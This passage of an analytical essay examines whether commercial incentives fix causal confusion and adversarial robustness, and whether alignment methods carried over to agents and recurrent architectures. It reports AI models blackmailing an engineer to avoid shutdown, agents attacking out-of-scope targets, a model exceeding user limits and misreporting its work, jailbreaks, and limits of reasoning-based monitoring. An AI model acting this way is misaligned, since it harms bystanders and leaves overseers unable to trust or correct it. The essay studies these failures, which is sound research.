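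Other failures make the model look accurate. Kirk and Krueger mention research on "performative prediction", in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 20% of a group of applicants will default, so the bank charges them a high interest rate. If about 20% default at that rate but only 10% would have at the ordinary one, the model will look accurate in the bank's records, which don't show that the bank's own decision caused half of the defaults. Much of the harm falls on the borrowers.

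Sometimes the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Such harm affects the developer mainly through lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, which may come late or never.

### Capabilities that don't need causal understanding

Kirk and Krueger's last reply to the objection was that mainstream research might pursue powerful capabilities that don't require causal understanding. There are many of these, such as transcribing speech and translating contracts. For such tasks, a model needs only the audio or text it is given, and its output doesn't change that input, so correlations are often good enough.

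Working around a model's lack of causal understanding often costs a company less than fixing it. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again until the tests pass, without knowing why the first attempt failed. The company can also have a person approve the model's actions, or sell the model only for uses where it works. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs an accurate causal model to cope with a very large set of changes, but a product only has to cope with the changes its customers commonly meet.

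Kirk and Krueger also considered the opposite outcome, writing that people will probably use language models less if the models behave badly in new situations and nobody can fix them. The two predictions are compatible, since companies can deploy confused models where confusion does little harm and hold them back where it does a lot. Companies would then have the most to gain from fixing confusion in the uses they can't yet sell.

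Those uses have changed since 2022, when language models mostly produced text for people to read. Companies now want to sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that is wrong about what its actions do will often fail at its job, so this part of Kirk and Krueger's reply is weaker than when they wrote it. It is still strong when the agent is confused about things its job doesn't depend on, such as how an action affects bystanders.

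### Adversarial examples

Kirk and Krueger gave adversarial examples, which researchers had described by 2013, as an example of a flaw that companies tolerate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that research on attacks had since flourished but progress on defences had been slow. Other researchers had quickly shown that the tests of most proposed defences were incorrect or incomplete.

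The problem is still unsolved. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) says that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems, such as resisting very small changes to an image. It argues that language models have made matters worse, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The best known is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But finding them took its experts increasingly long for some models and kinds of request.

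Companies released these systems anyway, as Kirk and Krueger expected. Lack of research doesn't explain this. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author noted in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety that one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations. They also reported that the usual defence for image models, training on adversarial examples, "dramatically reduces" accuracy on ordinary images. Most customers use ordinary images and rarely meet an adversarial one, so a company that adopted this defence would have a worse product to sell.

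AISI found that some jailbreaks now take longer to discover, which suggests that companies can make progress when they try. But some of the pressure to try probably comes from governments and the public, so the progress isn't due to commercial incentives alone.

Companies have more reason to fix causal confusion than adversarial examples, because an adversarial example usually needs an attacker, whereas a causally confused agent can fail through its own actions in front of a paying customer. The two problems are more alike when the confusion is in a reward model. Hendrycks and his co-author argue that if one AI system optimises a score that another assigns, it may exploit the score's mistakes much as an attacker would. The feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiment did this when it moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Customers see the behaviour of the system that a reward model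 helped to train, but not the reward model itself.

### Measuring which properties improve with capability

If ordinary progress improves a safety property, more capable models should generally have more of it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this for many safety benchmarks. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The method has three steps:

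1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Put them in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models out most. The capabilities score of model i is its weighted total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.
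3. Test the models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. If there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both measures except that the third and fourth swap places, then ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If one order is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1.

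For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. They treat anything below 40% as low. Some of their results:

| Property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying naturally difficult images | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
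| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Resisting small deliberate changes to images | Altered ImageNet images | −41.8% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
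| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

(The image results come from vision models, with accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability.)

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The two image results are the most relevant to out-of-distribution failure. Models that do better on ordinary photographs also do better on naturally difficult ones, as the incentive argument would imply, but they are no better at resisting deliberate attacks. None of the benchmarks directly tests for causal confusion.

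The results also fit Kirk and Krueger's view that causal confusion threatens understanding of human concepts less than it threatens reasoning with them. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between moral knowledge and moral conduct, though they warn against relying on it without measurements. Their paper lists plausible arguments on both sides of many such questions. For example, one could argue that a superintelligence wouldn't be fooled by a slightly altered image, or that attackers will become more capable too. They found that such arguments predicted the correlations poorly.

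Even the choice of metric can change the result. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. Because the Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, a company could report better "calibration" when its model had only learned to answer more questions correctly.

### Later studies

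Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same property. The relation to capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that these patterns last.

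They also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, taken by 134 models, measured three separate abilities. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation. Incentives could therefore improve one kind of safety without improving another, or even make the other worse. In both studies, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Customers dislike needless refusals, so commercial pressure may make models worse at refusing harmful requests.

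The least encouraging results are about how agents behave. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, combined two tests of knowledge and reasoning into a rough measure of capability. This measure had a correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found only a weak relation to general capability. The two studies' results differ on whether capability makes behavior worse, but neither suggests that behavior improves automatically as models become more capable.

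Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable small samples are. A correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models became +0.02 across 18. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample, but with 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty. Their −31.4% for jailbreaks is within that range, so it does not clearly show that capable models are easier to jailbreak. The strongest correlations in their table are far outside that range.

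Even a strong correlation across past models doesn't guarantee that a problem will go away. The correlation measures only how the models rank, so it could be perfect while the best model still failed half the time. It also combines the effects of capability and of developers' choices. A rich company can spend more on both computing power and safety training, and if it stopped the safety training because capability seemed to be enough, the correlation might disappear.

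New training methods can change the relation too, so Ren and colleagues recommend checking it again whenever developers adopt one. They say some older tests of adversarial robustness may once have measured something distinct from capability, but performance on them now largely tracks capability. A future method could also separate two properties that have so far improved together.

### What a safety researcher should work on

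Hendrycks and his co-author asked two questions about each research area. How much will general progress in AI help with the problem, and how much will work on the problem raise general capability? They gave adversarial robustness their highest rating for importance and their lowest for neglect. They still thought it was worth a safety researcher's time, because general progress "barely" helps with it and almost none of the methods for image models raise general capability. (They made an exception for adversarial text written by people, which seemed to make language models more capable.)

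*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the crowded field was overlooking some problems, such as attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance.

Critch gave robustness a low priority partly because companies were already working on it. Hendrycks and his co-author agree that it gets a lot of work, but a problem can remain unsolved despite that, as adversarial examples have. *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, advises safety researchers to stop working on a problem if more capable models are likely to fix it, even if current models handle it badly. Hendrycks's advice on naturally occurring shifts is therefore close to Critch's, but they differ over problems that persist as models improve.

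A general cure for causal confusion does badly on Hendrycks's second question. Kirk and Krueger expected it to cause a sudden leap in competence, which would be a very large gain in capability. Alignment researchers following Critch's reasoning would leave the cure to companies because companies want it, while Hendrycks's reasoning would lead them to avoid it because success would speed up AI development.

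Narrower projects are less likely to advance capabilities. For example, a method that detects when a finished model is relying on a spurious correlation would leave that model's capabilities unchanged, though developers might use the results to train a better one. Under either kind of advice, researchers would still need to study whatever solution companies find, because Kirk and Krueger's transfer condition depends on how that solution changes language models, and companies have little commercial reason to find out whether older alignment research still applies.

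### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that incentives sometimes stop a flawed product. The company announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to release the model in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that internal tests had found the model better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done.

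This counts against the idea that companies will deploy whatever sells. OpenAI held back a planned release, at least for now, over faults in conduct rather than competence. But these faults are among the easiest for commercial incentives to address. They appeared in tests before release, and customers have obvious reasons to dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also under public scrutiny after several incidents with its agents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was commercial.

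Commercial incentives may also have helped create the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Customers want an agent that gets past obstacles, but some obstacles are limits set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that balancing persistence against staying within scope remains difficult. OpenAI has not established that the training against laziness caused the decline.

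GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release earlier in September, had shown a related fault in AISI's tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it attacked targets after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, better causal understanding would not obviously have helped in the runs where the model recognised the limit and crossed it.

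### Mainstream or alignment-specific?

It is hard to say whether the work that found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was alignment-specific. OpenAI's safety team was checking whether the model did what people intended, which is the aim of alignment-specific work. But the definition also requires that nobody would do the work for capability alone, and a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to check that they follow instructions. AISI's tests are easier to classify because AISI is a government body with no model to sell. Testing whether a model will resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario also has less immediate commercial value than testing whether it reports its work accurately.

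The distinction between alignment-specific work and mainstream machine learning is easier to apply to some tasks than to others, and fixing a single fault can involve both. An alignment researcher may invent a test, a product team may adopt it, and ordinary fine-tuning may fix the fault it reveals. This fits Shah's description of alignment research that looks very much like capabilities research.

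The case for leaving causal confusion to mainstream machine learning is weaker if that term includes the safety teams inside companies. The field may then solve the problem partly because people who care about alignment work on those teams. Critch similarly gave the growth of AI safety part of the credit for robustness in reinforcement learning becoming less neglected. The prediction that the field will solve causal confusion then depends on those people continuing their work, so it can't also be a reason for them to stop.

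For any particular failure, it is more useful to ask who would notice it and who would pay to fix it. OpenAI noticed the failure in GPT-6.1 Astra and plans to investigate the cause while continuing to refine the model. Training the model to give up sooner might keep it within its limits but would also remove some of the persistence that customers want, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to look for a better solution.

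## Whether alignment findings have carried over as language models changed

Agents such as GPT-6.1 Astra differ enough from the language models of 2022 to allow a rough test of the transfer condition. The test is rough because the condition concerns a solution to causal confusion, and companies changed their models for other reasons, without showing that they had solved it. Still, mainstream researchers made these changes without trying to preserve alignment findings, and one can check which findings still hold.

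### What changed after 2022

Preference fine-tuning became the normal last stage of training after OpenAI released InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Some developers later used a model instead of people to compare outputs, and others trained on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Kirk and Krueger listed online fine-tuning with human preferences as a possible solution to causal confusion, but companies adopted preference fine-tuning to make models follow instructions and avoid offensive answers.

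From 2024, developers who wanted better scores in maths and coding added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* and similar studies examine the open models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, many of them trained on mathematics in this way. This training is also online fine-tuning, since the model learns from its own attempts. It avoids Kirk and Krueger's concern about whether people could supply enough feedback, but it carries the risk Byrnes described of rewarding cheating that succeeds.

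The same training made models reason at length before they answer. By 2022, researchers had found that models do better on complex problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, without supervised examples, led DeepSeek-R1 to check its own work and reason for much longer. Such models also "overthink", repeating steps without becoming more accurate. Long reasoning resembles the most speculative solution of 2022, extracting causal knowledge through language. A model asked about shorts and ice cream can now write that hot weather probably explains both, and use that in its answer.

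Companies then gave models search engines, web browsers and the ability to run programs, and let them work on long tasks. This meant that systems trained largely by prediction were choosing actions, as Kirk and Krueger had warned. Developers now do some of the training in simulated workplaces, where the model's own actions affect what happens next. This is only a small step towards the online training on Kirk and Krueger's list, because developers normally stop changing the model's weights before customers use it.

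Invariance methods have played no visible part in how language models have changed. The transformer is still in use, although many models now use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks. The changes have therefore been a fairly mild test of most findings from 2022, since they applied new kinds of training to a familiar kind of network.

### Steering vectors

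A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction without retraining it. To make one, they write questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour they want. They record the activity at one layer of the network for each answer and average the differences:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) ]

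Here x is a question, y₊ and y₋ are the two answers, a is the recorded activity and D is the set of examples. When the model is in use, researchers add λv at the same layer. A larger λ strengthens the effect, and a negative λ reverses it. In early work in 2023, researchers reported that such vectors could increase or decrease sycophancy, among other traits, in Llama 2, a chat model from Meta.

Tan, Chanin, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested the reliability of steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to the model's preference for the wanted answer over the other as λ changes. If that preference rises from 1 to 3 as λ goes from −1 to 1, steerability is 1. If the preference falls as λ rises, steerability is negative and the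 vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. This was partly because of a spurious pattern. Many vectors worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label (A or B) or wording (yes or no), even though the researchers had balanced both in the data. Balancing had been much more effective on Waterbirds.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769. When the researchers changed the prompts, for example by instructing the model to show less of the behaviour, the correlation was 0.586. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. This is encouraging for the transfer condition, though both models are chat transformers released within a year of each other. Vectors also tended to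 transfer less well between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This is a problem for alignment, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

Later researchers tried steering on models that reason at length. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) made vectors for behaviors such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on an example. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the behavior more common and subtracting it made the behavior rarer in both DeepSeek-R1-Distill models tested. The experiment suggests that steering still worked after the change in training, although none of these behaviors is an alignment property like honesty.

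Individual vectors can also survive some training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained to improve one model's reasoning often kept part of its effect in a closely related model. This is probably because fine-tuning leaves many internal directions roughly unchanged. The two models share most of their training history, so this is about the most favourable case for transfer.

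Reasoning models made it harder to choose the points from which to build a steering vector. In a multiple-choice question, the researcher knows exactly where the behaviour occurs, but whether a reasoning model stops to reconsider depends partly on chance. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* therefore treats this choice as a separate problem.

Researchers have made some progress on predicting when steering will fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports two useful signs: how closely the individual differences a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) point in the same direction as their average, and how cleanly the activity for wanted answers separates from the activity for unwanted ones. A researcher can calculate both from the examples used to build the vector, and so get some warning before relying on it.

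### Tools for reading a different kind of network

Recurrent networks are a harder test. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, while a recurrent network keeps a running summary of what it has read, called its state. Two recent recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers of the same size. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether three methods that had worked on transformers also work on these networks.

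The researchers compared steering in Mamba and in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most 0.2 in the transformer, but these maximums are for different behaviours, so they aren't directly comparable. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. The researchers could also steer a model by altering its state directly. When they asked an RWKV model for a story about dogs and pushed its state once in the direction of "use French", it wrote the story in French. Steering the state and the ordinary activity together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

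Another method, the tuned lens, turns the activity at each layer into a prediction of the next word, so researchers can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. It worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on transformers, with better predictions at later layers.

The result most relevant to alignment involved models trained to give false answers. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly if it mentioned Bob. They then trained simple probes to read the right answer from the model's internal activity, using only easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, where the model's output was wrong, the better probes still identified the right answer, scoring more than 70% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The same had been true of transformers. But the false answers in this experiment depended on a name in the prompt,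 and the probes might work less well on a model that deceived people to achieve its own goals.

Feature dictionaries have had a closer examination. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the network's activity x as a sum of "features", each of which ideally has one meaning:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),  x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

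The number fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is the pattern it contributes. Training makes the sum match x while penalising activity in the features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers had used this method on transformers to find thousands of features that people could interpret.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether Mamba (130 million parameters) has the same features as Pythia, a transformer (160 million parameters) trained on the same dataset. They ran a million tokens (words or parts of words) through both models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature with the most similar activity. They also made two comparisons without Mamba to show how much mismatch to expect anyway.

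| Pythia compared with | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the random initialization lowers feature similarity by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only another 0.02. When the researchers compared individual units instead of features, they found almost no similarity, so they needed the dictionaries to make the comparison. They also found that both models continue repeated patterns using a similar internal mechanism, except that Mamba often stores information about a word one position later. Krueger co-wrote a related 2024 study of how far different language models share a space of features.

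The best matches were mostly very simple features, such as one for a punctuation mark or a word ending. Matches for more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues think that such pairs often share a theme but differ in how strongly they respond to particular examples. A feature for deception would presumably be complex, so we can infer little from the average of 0.74 about whether one could find it in a new architecture.

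Each model also needs its own dictionary. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses a downloaded dictionary for its small Pythia model but trains its own for Mamba, because no robust public one existed for the layers it needed. *WriteSAE* (2026) adapts the method to a recurrent network's state, which has no direct equivalent in transformers.

Even a mixture of experts, which is still a transformer, complicates some methods. In activation patching, researchers learn what the activity at one point in a network does by replacing it and observing how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in a mixture of experts, the replacement can also change which subnetworks later layers use. It is then hard to tell whether the output changed because of the replaced information or because the rest of the input went through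 different subnetworks.

### Safety training from chat to agents

Preference training had made chat models fairly good at refusing harmful requests, but Anthropic found that the same training often didn't work for agents. In tests it published in 2025, models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas. In one, the models learned that an engineer who was about to shut them down was having an affair, and some of them blackmailed the engineer.

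Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Anthropic's Claude 4 models had done this mainly because nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. When the model had to act, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from stories about rogue AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

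The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples they had made of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model was also bad at evaluating conduct in these situations.

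Examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasons worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%. The researchers then got the same result with one twenty-eighth of the data by using ordinary conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

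Training on conversations could therefore influence how an agent acted, although Anthropic's earlier training conversations had not. Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader assessment of misconduct than training on near-copies of the test. The broader assessment matters because training on near-copies can improve the test score without fixing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test.

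Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training also targeted harmlessness. In its public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. These are Anthropic's results for its own models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully, and that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models grow.

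Training for agent work can also undo a model's existing safety training. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama chat models to use a search engine. In one test condition, the models' search queries were up to 68.6% less safe than before the training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless web browsing and coding tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful ones, whether the agents were built on open models or closed commercial ones.

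Yang and colleagues repaired the damage with a technique closely related to steering. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that controlled how safe the searches were, and saw that training gradually moved the models towards its harmful end. Adding a penalty for moving that way restored the original level of safety without making the models less accurate, and needed no examples of harmful requests. A method developed on chat models thus restored the effect of another method, preference training, after a change that neither had been designed for.

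The evidence is mixed on whether later training erodes safety training. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut that found that safety training in agents persists through later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differs from that in chat. Plaut's findings may differ from Yang and colleagues' because of what the later training rewards. Yang and colleagues' agents learned to search well, and nothing in that training discouraged harmful searches.

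Safety may also be hard to carry from one task to another for a deeper reason. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares systems that imitate a safe teacher with systems that imitate a teacher who does the same tasks but ignores safety. Both learned their training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new tasks. The paper suggests this is because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For example, an agent that tidies a hard disk should make a backup first, while one that handles medical records may have to avoid making extra copies. If this is right, more examples of safe conduct may not be enough. Anthropic's success with explanations fits this account, since a reason for being careful can apply to many tasks that call for different precautions.

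### Written reasoning as a new source of evidence

Developers had language models reason at length in writing to make them more capable. This also gave alignment researchers written reasoning to study, which they had barely had before. In 2022 a researcher could prompt a model for a few intermediate steps, but few models routinely wrote pages of reasoning before acting.

A model's written reasoning can help separate failures that look the same from outside. In Anthropic's blackmail test, one model wrote that it had to act because its shutdown would prevent it from achieving its main goal. It also wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail. This looks much more like a wrong priority than a mistake about what blackmail is or what it would lead to. For the ice-cream seller who gives away shorts, a written plan might show whether the aim was to sell ice cream or to get people to wear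 shorts.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only to the extent that it reflects what determines the model's action. A model can reach a decision in some other way and write a respectable justification for it. Training can also weaken the connection, because a model penalized for writing about misconduct may stop writing about it but continue the misconduct. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning was less dependable as evidence in its newest model. Researchers have built methods on written reasoning since 2024, and about two years later, those methods will carry over to newer models only if written reasoning remains dependable enough.

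### Changes that could matter more

All of these models learned mostly from human text, stopped learning before release and did much of their reasoning in words. Researchers are working on systems that would lack one or more of these features.

Continual learning after deployment has made the least visible progress in commercial products. Agents can keep notes and consult them later, and companies regularly train new models on data that older models have influenced, but a customer's agent doesn't normally change its own weights as it works. No alignment finding has been properly tested on an agent that does. The closest evidence comes from models that went through one more stage of training, and it is mixed. Anthropic's improvements lasted through further training on harmlessness, while training on ordinary searches damaged the safety of Yang and colleagues' agents. An agent that learned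 from its customers would be closer to the second case. To test this properly, researchers would have to train an agent on months of routine work and check its conduct repeatedly along the way.

Some small research models reason without words. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model to feed its internal activity back into itself as the next reasoning step, instead of choosing a word. This method did better than written reasoning on some logic problems and worse on school mathematics. If large models reasoned this way, people could no longer read their reasoning directly and would have to rely on tools such as probes and the tuned lens. The results for Mamba and RWKV are slightly reassuring because those tools worked on networks that carry information forward in an unfamiliar form. But the tools recovered only single answers and next words, and following a long plan through a series of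 internal states would be much harder.

World models trained with other objectives would be a bigger departure. LeCun proposes hiding part of a video from a network and training it to predict an abstract description of the missing part, ignoring unpredictable details. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, was trained this way on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It can plan a robot arm's movements by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the action whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company to develop such systems.

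Findings about chat training mostly don't apply to a planner of this kind, which has no assistant's character to shape and receives its goal as a picture. Sparse autoencoders should be usable, since they need only a network's internal activity, but nobody appears to have used them or steering vectors on such a planner to answer an alignment question. Research on confused rewards may be more relevant, because the planner measures success by closeness to the goal in its own abstract description and so could ignore anything the description leaves out. The learned reward of Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had a similar flaw.

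### Which findings survived

The cases fall roughly into the following groups. "Rework" means that researchers had to change the method or the training data rather than just rerun the same procedure.

| Finding or method | Later system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors can shift behaviour | Reasoning models, Mamba, RWKV | Carried over, including the unreliability |
| Probes can find the truth behind a false answer | Mamba | Carried over |
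| Dictionaries reveal interpretable features | Mamba, RWKV | Carried over, with rework needed to study the recurrent state |
| Preference training makes models refuse harmful requests | Search agents | Weakened, then restored after rework |
| Safety training on conversations makes a model behave well | Claude 4 models as agents | Lost, then recovered with different data |
| A preference model trained for chat can judge good conduct | Claude 4 models as agents | Lost |

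Methods for studying or adjusting a network's internal activity carried over better than training meant to produce good behaviour. This is roughly as expected, because a measurement method can work whether or not the network behaves well. This pattern also means that the losses were in the findings that protect people most directly. Anthropic recovered from its loss within about a year, but only after it had found the problem through testing.

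These studies are not a representative sample. Nobody has listed what alignment researchers believed in 2022 and checked each item. Paulo and colleagues chose methods they had reason to expect would work on recurrent networks, and a researcher whose method fails on a new architecture may never publish the failure. The studies of Mamba and RWKV used models with at most seven billion parameters, which are far less capable than the systems that worry people. There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers look hardest for broken safety training where they suspect it, so the agent studies may make losses seem more common than they are.

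A fairer test would start with a random sample of findings published in a given year, chosen before anyone knew whether they would hold up on later models. Researchers would state in advance what result would count as survival for each finding, then repeat the original experiment on several later models. They would include a comparison like Wang and colleagues' second Pythia model to show how much the result varies when nothing important has changed. To test the newest systems, researchers outside the companies would need enough access to run these experiments and inspect the models' internal activity.

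The list would also have to be long to give a precise estimate. If 14 of 20 findings survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If 70 of 100 survived, the range would be about 60% to 79%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to changes like those since 2022, in which developers kept the pretrained language model and added to it.
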